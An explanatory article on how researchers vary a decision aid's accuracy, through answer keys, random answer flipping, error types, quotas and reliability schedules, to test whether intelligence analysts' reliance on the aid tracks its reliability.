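# Varying a decision aid's accuracy to test whether analysts' reliance tracks its reliability

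## Why researchers control the aid's accuracy

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer, which its user may accept or reject. Researchers can study how people use such aids by varying how often the aid is right and observing whether people follow its advice more or less as a result. The idea that people should trust a machine as far as its performance warrants comes from research on operators of industrial automation. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, trace the idea's spread to medical diagnosis, law enforcement and financial investment. The method is particularly appealing in intelligence analysis because analysts often work on questions whose answers never become known.

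An analyst might have to judge why a hostile state has moved armoured units to a border. She first thinks the state intends to attack. The aid's answer, based on the same reporting, is that the move is a bluff, and she adopts that answer in her draft. No attack follows. The aid may have been right about the intention, or the state's leaders may have meant to attack and then changed their minds or been deterred when the other side reinforced the border. Unless someone obtains a record of what those leaders decided, nobody will learn whether the aid was right.

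According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April that AI tools would help analysts draft key judgments, the headline conclusions of an intelligence report, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He added that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

### Judgments that nobody can mark

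Ground truth is the fact that would show a judgment to be right or wrong. Analysts can eventually check it for some intelligence questions, such as the range of a missile. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, follows Gregory Treverton in calling questions with a clear, checkable answer "puzzles" and those without one "mysteries". An adversary's intentions are usually mysteries, since they depend on a few people who may not have made up their minds.

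Intelligence agencies have tried to check the accuracy of their own assessments, but they could not always tell which were right. In 1951, according to Riehle, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had 36 of its assessments of Communist intentions reviewed against later events. The reviewers counted 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". An assessment could be too vague to prove wrong. In March 1950, for example, the committee considered when the Soviet Union would feel ready to risk a major war. Its answer indicated that war was unlikely before 1952, but was otherwise so open-ended that it could have applied to the rest of the Cold War. The CIA ran similar studies from the 1950s, with a category for judgments that evaluators could not classify as right or wrong, and one evaluator concluded that the task had proved in many respects impossible. Today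 the office that grades American intelligence products each year scores them on every official standard of analytic craft except accuracy.

Waiting longer does not always show whether a forecast was sound. A warning can lead a government to prevent the event, which makes a sound forecast look mistaken. A paper on forecast accuracy from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, lists this among the standard objections to scoring forecasts. The paper also lists the objection that in many cases nobody will ever know whether the forecast event occurred.

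Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) make a serious counterargument in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. They accept that we may learn little from a single estimate, but argue that we can learn a good deal from many. If events that analysts call "unlikely" happen about as often as events they call "likely", we can tell that something is wrong without judging any particular estimate. The argument is convincing for estimates whose outcomes eventually become known, but not all do. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite the American judgment of 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, which concerned a past event but still could not be proved because there was too little information. Scoring estimates in bulk also measures only the finished product, which combines the analyst's thinking with the aid's advice. An office could have an excellent average even if its analysts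 took the aid's advice in the wrong cases and compensated elsewhere.

### Trust and reliance

The border case concerns what the analyst did with the advice, which is separate from how she felt about the aid. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means letting the aid's recommendation determine one's answer. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

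People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See describe examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit. Researchers who study AI advice call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give the usual definitions, in which a person over-relies by accepting incorrect advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice.

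Under these definitions, the analyst relied well if the troop movement was a bluff, but over-relied if it was a planned attack that the leaders called off. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, which differ only in a fact she cannot obtain.

The usual definitions of over-reliance can also misclassify sensible behaviour even when the facts are available. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions with a reliability of 80 per cent, meaning that 80 per cent of its recommendations are correct (experimenters also use the word in other senses). The person working alone is right 60 per cent of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. In a hundred questions the two will disagree on about 44, with the aid right on 32 of these and the person on 12. If she cannot tell which disagreements are which, her best policy is to take the aid's answer every time, but the usual definition then counts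 the 12 questions she would have got right alone as over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition for related reasons. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the aid's recommendation when it differs from her own answer, and they compare it with the rate at which an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information would follow it. Relying more often than that is over-reliance, and relying less often is under-reliance. This is fairer to the person because it separates a bad policy from bad luck. It does not solve the border case, because the rational rate depends on how often the aid and the analyst are each right, which can only be found by checking their answers against ground truth.

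### The inference from a change in accuracy

Researchers vary the aid's accuracy to test whether accuracy has any influence on an analyst's decision to accept a recommendation. This is a narrower question than whether she should have accepted it.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give the reasoning in causal terms. They call trust in an AI model warranted if the model's real capability causes it. Their example is a user who trusts a system because it has a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user's trust may often land on a capable system. But if someone degraded the model and left the interface alone, the user would go on trusting it as before, and that shows the trust to be unwarranted even while the system performs well. From this they draw a test in three steps:

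1. Measure the person's trust in the aid.
2. Change the aid's real capability, for instance by handicapping it or by replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure the trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

Benk and Sokol report that the typical study now manipulates how trustworthy the aid is and measures how much people rely on it, rather than how much they trust it.

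To test whether accuracy affects reliance, the experimenter has to change the aid's accuracy and nothing else. The look of the screen, the wording of the advice and the difficulty of the questions have to stay the same or differ only by chance between conditions. If reliance then falls when accuracy falls, accuracy must have been among the causes. Jacovi and colleagues add that the person must depend on the aid and have something to lose if it is wrong, which a classroom exercise can easily fail to ensure. If someone already knows the answer or does not care about it, clicking "accept" does not show whether they trust the aid.

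When reliance stays level as the aid's accuracy changes, the result is harder to interpret. The analyst may be relying on the aid's fluent prose or official status, or she may have seen no sign that its accuracy had changed. Steady reliance can also be sensible. If the aid's accuracy drops from 95 per cent to 85 and she would manage 60 on her own, she still does better by following it, so a change in reliance is not enough to show that she is relying on the aid well.

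Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability; when resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. An experiment that raises and lowers an aid's accuracy directly tests resolution, or its counterpart in behaviour. Researchers can find that an analyst's reliance responds to the aid's quality without learning whether she relies on it too much at every level.

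### The answer key

The method removes the need for ground truth about the analyst's real work, so nobody has to find out what the hostile state intended. But the experimenter normally still needs an answer key for the test items. Setting an aid to exactly 80 per cent accuracy over 40 questions means displaying the right answer on 32 of them and a wrong one on eight, which requires knowing the correct answers.

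Two published experiments show how researchers can control an aid's accuracy. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), people working with an AI had to execute or abort a planned trajectory. The researchers fixed the correct decision for each trial in advance, so they could make the AI right every time in one phase and 60 per cent of the time in the next, where it failed under specific weather conditions. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on emergency medicine, gave each participant 12 recommendations about blood transfusion and neurosurgery from a simulated aid. Nine were correct, for an accuracy of 75 per cent.

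Whoever writes an intelligence exercise can create an answer key by inventing a crisis and deciding what the fictional leaders want, or by using old cases that later evidence has settled. Either way, participants work on something a little different from a live mystery, and Benk and Sokol object to this difference. They borrow a distinction from decision theory between small-world problems, in which all the possible states and consequences are known, and large-world problems, in which some are unknown and perhaps unknowable. Saying that someone's trust is calibrated requires a way to establish whether the aid's outputs are correct, which large-world problems don't have. They argue that many experiments turn a large-world problem into a poorly formed small-world one, without acknowledging it, so that the method will fit.

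The objection is strongest against claims about how much analysts rely on an aid. An exercise with a stipulated answer cannot establish that analysts rely too much on a real aid when they assess real intentions. The objection is weaker against the finding that a group of analysts failed to react when their aid got much worse, although that finding applies to their daily work only if they treat the invented cases much as they treat real ones. Who takes part also matters, and in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices.

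### Announcing a reliability

An experimenter who varies only what people are told about the aid's accuracy does not need an answer key. The experimenter tells one group that the aid is right 90 per cent of the time and another that it is right 60 per cent of the time, then shows both groups the same recommendations. The procedure does not depend on whether any recommendation is correct, so the questions can be as unanswerable as the border case.

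When researchers tell two groups different accuracy figures for the same set of recommendations, the experiment tests how people respond to a claim about accuracy. Guo and colleagues distinguish a person's belief about how often the aid is right from how the person uses that belief when given a particular recommendation. The announced figure affects the belief. If reliance differs between the groups, participants took in the figure and acted on it. That result is useful to an agency that plans to issue its aids with accuracy ratings, but it doesn't show that participants would notice a change in the aid themselves. At least one of the figures must also be false, so researchers need to explain this to participants afterwards.

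### Flipping the aid's answers at random

A less obvious procedure changes the accuracy itself without anyone knowing what the accuracy is. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right on an unknown share *a* of them. Before each recommendation reaches the analyst, a program reverses it with probability *f*, paying no regard to the question or to what the aid answered. The analyst can now see a correct recommendation for either of two reasons. The aid was right and the program left its answer alone, which has probability *a*(1 − *f*), or the aid was wrong and the reversal happened to repair the error, which has probability (1 − *a*)*f*. Adding these gives the new accuracy *a′*:

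*a′* = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f* = (1 − 2*f*)*a* + *f*

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides, and noting that *f* − 0.5 equals −0.5(1 − 2*f*), leaves

*a′* − 0.5 = (1 − 2*f*)(*a* − 0.5)

If an aid with accuracy *a* gives yes-or-no answers and researchers flip a random fraction *f* of them, its margin over a coin toss, *a* − 0.5, is multiplied by 1 − 2*f*. With *a* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.25, 60 per cent of the answers are correct and unchanged, and 5 per cent are wrong but corrected by the flip. The new accuracy, *a′*, is therefore 0.65, and the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The algebra is well established in machine learning, where *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) uses the same formula for training labels that flip at random.

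| Original accuracy *a* | *f* = 0.10 | *f* = 0.25 | *f* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

An experimenter who picks *f* = 0.25 knows that accuracy has fallen and that its margin over chance has halved, even though she does not know which row of the table she is in. She does not know the exact drop in percentage points, only that it cannot exceed *f*. This is enough for the central inference, which needs a change of known direction, but not for judging whether the analyst's level of reliance was right before or after the change.

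The formula gives an expected value, and results in short sessions can differ from it. Over 20 questions, with *a* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.25, there is roughly a 12 per cent chance that the reversals correct at least as many answers as they spoil, leaving the aid no less accurate than before. Without an answer key the experimenter cannot detect this, so she needs long sessions or many participants.

The original accuracy also has to exceed 0.5, because reversing some of the answers of an aid that does worse than chance improves it. For example, an accuracy of 0.4 becomes 0.45 when *f* is 0.25. The experimenter therefore still needs a little ground truth, enough to have some reason to think that the aid does better than chance on this kind of question. The most likely source is the aid's record on similar questions that have resolved, though that record may be limited for mysteries.

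Random errors can also look unlike a real aid's errors. A real aid tends to fail on hard cases, but a random reversal is as likely to hit an easy one, where all the evidence points one way and the advice points the other. A participant who sees that may conclude that the software is broken rather than less accurate. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* avoided the problem by placing its incorrect recommendations on treatments that a statistical model rated as borderline, which requires knowing which recommendations are incorrect. Reversal suits a bare yes or no better than the drafted paragraphs that the CIA has in mind, because the reasons in the text would still support the original answer.

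The procedure deliberately gives people bad advice. This does little harm in an exercise, provided the participants are told afterwards and nothing they write goes to a reader as intelligence. The procedure should not be used in live work, where, with the figures above, an analyst who always followed the aid would get 35 answers in a hundred wrong instead of 20. On the questions for which the method is most attractive, nobody would be able to find the extra 15 errors and correct them.

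## What it means to set an aid's reliability

A single figure such as 80 per cent does not fully describe how good an aid is at detecting something. Suppose an aid screens satellite images for missile launchers. It flags 80 per cent of the images that contain a launcher (its hit rate) and 20 per cent of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). If 100 out of 1,000 images contain a launcher, the aid flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 180 of the 900 images without a launcher and correctly leaves the other 720 unflagged. It is right about 800 of the 1,000 images, so its overall accuracy is 80 per cent.

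The aid looks much worse to the analyst when she opens the flagged images, because only 80 of the 260 contain a launcher. The share of flags that are correct, about 31 per cent, is the aid's positive predictive value, and "reliability" meant this share in an experiment on radar images. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged images that are empty, is 720 out of 740, or 97 per cent.

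Both predictive values depend on prevalence, the proportion of items that are targets. With a prevalence of *p*, this aid's overall accuracy is 0.8*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which equals 0.8 whatever *p* is. Its positive predictive value is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*))

and it falls quickly as targets become rarer.

| Images with a launcher | Overall accuracy | Flags that are correct | Unflagged images that are empty |
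|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| 10% | 80% | 31% | 97% |
| 1% | 80% | 4% | 99.7% |

Overall accuracy stays level here only because the aid does equally well on both kinds of image. It can also be high for a useless aid. If 10 per cent of images contained launchers, an aid that never flagged anything would be 90 per cent accurate but would find no launchers.

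Researchers can therefore change how likely a flag is to be correct without altering the aid. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant with the help of an alarm. The researchers kept the alarm's threshold and its ability to tell faults from normal readings the same. They varied only how often faults occurred, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When participants could not check the alarms, those whose alarms were mostly false ignored many of them. An intelligence agency could similarly lower the share of correct flags by moving an aid from a region in crisis to a quiet one.

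The choice of figure also affects people who know from experience how an aid performs. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, gave 60 university students an aid that looked for people in drone photographs. The students could check the photographs themselves, but this interrupted a second task, using a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred. One version of the aid was 74 per cent accurate overall, but only 54 per cent of its alerts were correct, compared with 92 per cent of its silences. Each student was told either the overall accuracy, the two predictive values (the shares of alerts and of silences that were correct), or the hit rate and the share of empty scenes on which the aid stayed silent. After every trial, all the students learned whether they had been right.

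Students who knew the predictive values accepted the aid's silence without checking 84 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for those who knew the overall accuracy and 38 per cent for those who knew the hit rate. The figures students were given were all true and described the same aid. The researchers found no such difference in how students handled alerts, which every group checked more often than it needed to. Some students said that the joystick task was boring and that they preferred looking at the photographs.

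### Misses and false alarms

Two aids with the same overall accuracy can produce quite different behaviour if one mostly misses targets and the other mostly raises false alarms. People have reason to doubt an aid's alarms after a false alarm and its silence after a miss. Alarm researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and use "reliance" only for taking no action when the aid is silent, although both are reliance in the wider sense of letting the aid determine one's answer.

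Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, tested this with a simulated farm vehicle. An aid warned of deer ahead while participants did a separate steering task. The outside view stayed hidden unless they held down a key, so each press showed that they were checking the aid. The participants were 60 students, 60 adults aged 65 to 75 and 20 young adults who had driven farm vehicles. They were told that the aid was "very reliable, but not perfect", but were not given a figure. The program gave immediate feedback when they avoided a deer, collided with one or swerved unnecessarily.

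The hour contained 240 events, and the aid was wrong on 11 of them for every participant. In one condition, 10 of the errors were false alarms and 1 was a miss. In the other, 10 were misses and 1 was a false alarm.

| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Correct alarms | 50 of 60 (83%) | 50 of 51 (98%) |
| Correct silences | 179 of 180 (99%) | 179 of 189 (95%) |

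Among the students and older adults, participants whose aid's errors were mostly false alarms checked more of the alarms, and those whose aid's errors were mostly misses looked outside more often when the aid was silent. The aid was silent for about three-quarters of the hour, so the second group checked more in total. That group also gave the aid lower trust ratings, even though Sanchez had set the same penalty, one acre of lost crop, for failing to catch either kind of error.

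The errors were spread over the whole hour, and the students took time to learn the pattern. Those who met mostly false alarms stopped checking silences during the first 30 minutes. Those who met mostly misses began to accept alarms unchecked only in the second 30 minutes. Older adults in both conditions went on checking most alarms to the end. After a shorter session, researchers could easily have concluded that the type of error made no difference to how people treat alarms.

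Other experiments have not always found such a clear division. Schuler pooled results from earlier studies and found that people followed alarms more often as the positive predictive value rose, and accepted silence more often as the negative predictive value rose. But he also describes an experiment in which an aid that raised only false alarms made people less willing to accept its silence as well. This is plausible, since a false alarm is hard to overlook and may lower someone's opinion of the whole machine. Error type also matters for forecasts, as Short (2026) reports from two experiments with 208 and 163 participants in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*.

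For the students and older adults, Sanchez also varied when the errors came, spreading them over the hour or packing them into the first or second half. Trust ratings at the end were lowest when the errors had come in the second half, although the total number of errors was the same. People may give more weight to recent events, or half an hour of perfect performance may have raised their expectations, making the errors more disappointing. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Early errors also had lasting effects. Students who met false alarms in the first half were still checking most alarms in the second, when the aid made no mistakes. An average over the session does not show these effects, and the order in which a participant meets different accuracy levels matters for the same reason.

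### Stated and actual reliability

An experimenter who tells participants how reliable an aid is must set both its actual accuracy and its stated accuracy. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers kept the actual accuracy constant and varied the stated one. All participants did another task while using an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The researchers told one group that the aid was 60 per cent reliable, another 75 per cent and a third 90 per cent. They ran two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four.

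At first, each group expected the accuracy the researchers had announced. After the first day, the group told 90 per cent gave estimates no different from the true figure, while the group told 60 per cent kept underestimating the aid's accuracy until the end of both experiments. Yet the groups differed little in how much they used the aid, and use generally stayed level or rose with experience.

The reason the low figure lasted longer is unclear. People who doubt an aid might use it less and so see less of its good work, but levels of use were similar, so that explanation is unlikely here. For experimenters, the practical lesson is that perceived reliability may not predict reliance. Barg-Walkow and Rogers would have overestimated the effect of the false figures if they had asked only for estimates, and would have missed a mistaken belief that lasted through four days of experience if they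 had recorded only use.

Researchers who vary an aid's actual accuracy should give every group the same description of it. A vague description, like the one Sanchez used, is enough.

### The errors a participant happens to meet

Software can produce an 80 per cent reliable aid by giving each recommendation an independent 80 per cent chance of being correct. The aid's accuracy is then sure to match the planned rate only in the long run. Over *n* questions, the standard deviation of the accuracy a participant sees is √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), or about 9 percentage points when *n* is 20. Roughly one participant in five would see an aid that was right on 14 or fewer of the 20 questions (70 per cent at most), and another one in five would see an aid that was right on 18 or more.

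Chance variation in the aid's accuracy can spoil a comparison between accuracy levels. Suppose a participant answers 20 questions with the aid set to 80 per cent and another 20 with it set to 70. There is a 29 per cent chance that the second aid will give her at least as many correct recommendations as the first. If her reliance then stays level or rises, she has responded sensibly to what she saw, but an analysis based on the planned rates will count her as insensitive to accuracy. Longer sessions reduce this variation. Over 200 questions, the standard deviation of the aid's actual accuracy at the 80 per cent setting is below 3 percentage points.

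The alternative is a fixed quota, in which the experimenter decides how many errors the aid will make and shuffles only their positions. Du and colleagues did this for each block of 50 trials. They chose how well the aid should separate threats from empty scenes and how readily it should raise an alert, and decided that threats should appear in 30 per cent of trials. From these settings they calculated the expected number of each outcome and rounded it, which for the less accurate aid gave 13 hits, two misses, 11 false alarms and 24 correct silences. Every student got exactly those numbers. Sanchez also used a quota. If he had drawn errors independently at the same average rate, some participants would have seen about five errors in the hour and others about 17.

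Quotas make the remaining trials partly predictable. Someone who knows that the aid will be wrong on four questions in 20, and has already counted four errors, can safely accept the rest of its answers. The risk is greatest when participants know both the number of errors and the right answers, and when blocks are short. When targets are rare, a single miss also changes the hit rate sharply. A block of 50 images with a prevalence of 10 per cent contains only five targets, so an aid with a hit rate of 80 per cent finds four of them, and one more miss lowers the rate to 60 per cent.

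If the aid's errors are random and independent, participants can't predict later errors by counting earlier ones, and the errors are closer to how a real aid would fail. Experimenters should record the accuracy each participant actually encountered and analyse reliance against both that and the planned rate. Because the differences in accuracy between participants arose by chance, comparing participants also helps test whether reliance tracks accuracy.

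### Which items the aid gets wrong

A participant can learn from an aid's error only if she can recognise it. Without outcome feedback, her main clue is that the aid's answer differs from her own, and how informative that is depends on how accurate her own answers are. If she answers 40 easy yes-or-no questions with 95 per cent accuracy, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, she will disagree with an aid that is 80 per cent accurate on about nine questions, and with one that is 60 per cent accurate on about 16.

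If the questions are hard and she is right on only 55 per cent of them, she will disagree with the 80 per cent aid on about 19 questions and with the 60 per cent aid on about 20. The 60 per cent aid makes twice as many errors, but she has almost no way to notice, because most of her disagreements with either aid come from her own mistakes.

Errors on easy questions also reduce people's trust in the aid on other questions. In target-detection experiments, participants whose aid failed on easy items mistrusted it more on difficult items than participants whose aid failed only on difficult items. An experimenter who lowers accuracy by adding errors on easy questions may therefore see a much larger drop in reliance than one who adds the same number on hard questions, though both could report the same change in reliability.

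*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes an experiment on steering ships away from each other in which the aid was programmed to make more errors on harder problems, as real aids do. This makes the experiment more realistic but the errors harder to spot. Errors are easier to spot on easy problems, but people hardly need advice on them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that participants were more accurate with a highly reliable aid than with a less reliable one on a difficult task, but found no difference on an easy task. A study that uses only easy questions could therefore show that people notice an aid's errors but reveal little about when they depend on it.

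The particular cases can matter as much as anything the experimenter does on purpose. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 lay adults in the UK an AI system's assessments of skin lesions, with explanatory cues such as a map of the pixels that influenced the result. Participants knew the system's general accuracy but never learned the correct diagnoses. The experimental treatment was the introduction to the system, which had five versions. The fullest included examples and a warning that small distortions, such as blurring, could change the system's prediction. The researchers also divided the cases into five packages of 15 and randomly assigned each participant to one.

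The researchers scored calibration as the gap between a participant's ratings and the system's measured performance. On average, the package accounted for about 31 per cent of the variance in calibration scores for trust in individual assessments, and 33 per cent for estimates of their accuracy. The introduction added about 3 per cent to each.

That contrast arises partly because most of the performance measures differed from package to package, so the gap would vary between packages even if every participant had given the same rating. The difference is much smaller in the raw ratings, which are a fairer test. Packages explained 6.4 per cent of the variance in trust and 6.8 per cent in estimated accuracy, and the introduction added 5.4 and 5.0 per cent. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the package explained 0.2 per cent and the introduction 2.4 per cent. Ventura and colleagues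 did not measure whether people followed the advice, but their raw figures show that the particular 15 cases someone happens to see can shift judgments about individual cases at least as much as a deliberate treatment.

The packages differed in many ways besides the system's accuracy, including its apparent confidence and the lesions it assessed. If an experimenter used one package for an 80 per cent condition and another for a 60 per cent condition, she could not tell whether a change in reliance came from the accuracy or from the cases. The usual remedy is to rotate the errors. She can split 40 questions into five groups of eight and prepare five versions of the 80 per cent condition, with the aid wrong on a different group in each. The 60 per cent condition also has five versions, with the aid wrong on two groups in each. Across participants, every question then appears at both accuracy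 levels, and the aid is right on each question in some versions and wrong in others.

Another approach is to keep most trials identical across conditions. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared aids that were 65 and 90 per cent reliable at advising people which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Ninety trials, three-quarters of the total, were the same in both conditions. Identical trials matter because a participant who judges each recommendation on its merits will reject more of them when more are wrong, even without having formed any view of the aid. If the two groups respond differently to the same question with the same advice, the cause must be something else they have seen or heard.

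In this experiment it could have been either, because the stated reliability changed along with the actual one. The researchers described one aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the other as "highly reliable", though they did not disclose the exact figures. They also counted a trial as unreliable whenever the aid presented inaccurate information, even if it recommended the right vehicle, so the less reliable aid may have given good advice on more than 65 per cent of trials.

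## Changing reliability while one person uses the aid

Analysts differ widely in how readily they take advice, and those differences can hide the effect of an aid's accuracy. Suppose an agency gives ten analysts an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time and another ten an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time, then measures how often each analyst follows the advice. If individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of about 9 points. Chance could then produce a gap of 10 or 15 points even if both groups had used the same aid.

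In a within-subject design, every analyst uses the aid at both reliability levels. Someone who accepts nearly everything will do so at both levels, so her general readiness to take advice drops out when the experimenter subtracts one acceptance rate from the other. If *ρ* is the correlation between people's rates at the two levels, the standard error with *n* people is 20√(2(1 − *ρ*)/*n*) points. With a correlation of 0.7, the same 20 analysts give a standard error of 3.5 points. The agency would need about 133 analysts to get that precision from two separate groups.

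Small samples can be enough when the effect is large. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* compared reliabilities of 60 and 90 per cent in the same 24 people and found clearly higher trust ratings at 90 per cent.

The drawback of changing reliability while one person uses the aid is carry-over, meaning that experience at one level affects behaviour at the next. An analyst who has just watched an aid fail repeatedly will probably start the next block suspicious of it, even if it has become much more reliable. Experimenters usually counterbalance the order, so that half the participants start with the high level and half with the low level, as *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* did with a set of robot-handling scenarios.

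Counterbalancing cancels anything that affects the second block equally in both orders, such as tiredness, but not carry-over that pulls reliance towards the previous level. Suppose that, without carry-over, analysts would follow a good aid on 80 per cent of the trials where their own first answer differs from the aid's, and a poor aid on 60 per cent. With carry-over, they follow the good aid on only 70 per cent of these trials after using the poor one, and the poor aid on 64 per cent after using the good one. Averaged over both orders, the rates are 75 and 62 per cent, so a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 13. The first blocks are free of carry-over, but an experimenter who analyses only those is again comparing different people.

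### Choosing a schedule

The choice of reliability schedule, the planned sequence of accuracy levels over a session, depends on whether the experimenter wants to compare two levels of accuracy or learn how people respond when an aid changes. Carry-over from one level to the next interferes with the comparison, but it is what a study of people's responses to change aims to measure.

Counterbalanced blocks work well for comparing levels of accuracy, but an average over a block hides how long people took to adjust. To show this better, the experimenter can hold the aid's accuracy at one level, change it once and then track reliance question by question. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes measuring both the largest drop from a person's earlier performance and the average shortfall after the change. For example, someone who answered 80 per cent of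 questions correctly before the change, and 48, 60, 68 and 72 per cent in the four blocks after it, lost 40 per cent of her earlier performance at worst and 22.5 per cent on average.

Liu applied this to data from a chess experiment in which the AI's quality dropped at a known point. Performance fell sharply and then partly recovered, although only ten trials followed the drop in quality. Worse advice lowers performance even if people use it just as before, so the fall in performance alone does not show that reliance changed.

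Reliability can also rise or fall in small stages, as it might when conditions gradually drift away from a system's training data. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes test software that can adjust reliability within a session to simulate a system that is gradually failing or improving. A gradual change is more realistic than a sudden one in some settings, but it is harder to interpret because participants on a rising schedule always meet the higher levels later, when they are also more practised and more tired. Experimenters therefore usually run both a rising group and a falling group. If reliance rises in the first and falls in the second, time on the task cannot explain both changes.

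In a drop with recovery, the aid starts at a high level of accuracy, gets worse for a while and then returns to its original accuracy. The experimenter can compare how much the same person relies on the aid before and after the drop, when its accuracy is the same. If she relies on it less afterward, the drop may have had a lasting effect, or she may be tired after an hour at the screen.

### Why one group's aid should stay the same

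People change during an experiment even when the aid's reliability stays the same. They learn the task, so they need less help, and later they get bored. A comparison group whose aid stays equally reliable throughout shows how much of the change in reliance would have happened anyway.

Suppose an aid's accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent halfway through a session, and participants' rate of following it on disagreement trials falls from 70 to 55 per cent. In a second group, whose aid stays at 90 per cent accuracy, the rate falls from 70 to 62 per cent. The drop in accuracy then accounts for about 7 of the first group's 15-point decline. Without the second group, an experimenter would have attributed all 15 points to the drop in accuracy, about twice its actual effect.

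The experimenter should choose the constant aid's reliability according to what needs to be equal between the groups. If reliability changes once, the natural comparison is an aid that stays at the starting level. If reliability alternates between high and low, a constant aid at the average level gives both groups the same total number of errors.

When the pool of analysts is small, a separate group takes up a large share of it. One alternative is to stagger the change so that the aid gets worse after 40 questions for some analysts, 60 for others and 80 for the rest. If each analyst's reliance falls soon after her aid gets worse, fatigue is an unlikely cause. Another alternative is to include questions on which the aid gives no advice. Liu treats unaided performance as a placebo check, because a drop in the AI's quality should not affect it. If unaided answers get worse at the same time,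 people are probably tired or the questions have become harder.

### Classifying ships with a changing aid

Three experiments on ship classification combined several of these schedules. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of the experiments, and a separate paper by the same team reports the third. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) analyses all three together. The participants were 260 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia, who received course credit. The 2024 analysis excluded 20 of them who did not seem engaged with the task.

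Participants saw ships as small white circles on a map of the sea. They used a set of rules to put each ship into one of six classes, such as cargo vessel, and said how likely they were to be right. The aid then recommended a class, which they could accept or reject. After every decision, the screen showed the correct class, their own answer and the aid's. They then used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

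Participants in the first experiment each made 120 decisions, and those in the others each made 160. The eight groups had the following reliabilities, in per cent.

| Experiment and group | Decisions 1–40 | 41–80 | 81–120 | 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high start | 90 | 75 | 75 | – |
| 1, low start | 60 | 75 | 75 | – |
| 2, high start | 95 | 55 | 95 | 55 |
| 2, low start | 55 | 95 | 55 | 95 |
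| 2, constant | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 3, small drop | 90 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| 3, medium drop | 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| 3, large drop | 90 | 30 | 90 | 90 |

The researchers did not warn participants of any change in reliability. In the third experiment they told participants at the start that the aid's past performance indicated a reliability of 90 per cent, and in the other two they gave no figure. They fixed the number of errors in each small block of decisions. At 90 per cent reliability in the third experiment, for instance, the aid was right on exactly nine decisions in every ten.

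From decision 41, both groups in the first experiment used an aid with the same reliability, so any remaining difference between them must come from their first 40 decisions. In the second experiment, the constant group's aid had the same average reliability as the aids of the two alternating groups, and this group shows how estimates develop without large changes in reliability. In the third experiment, differences between the three groups in the last 80 decisions can show that a larger drop did more harm than a smaller one. They cannot show whether the small drop did any harm, because there was no group whose aid stayed at 90.

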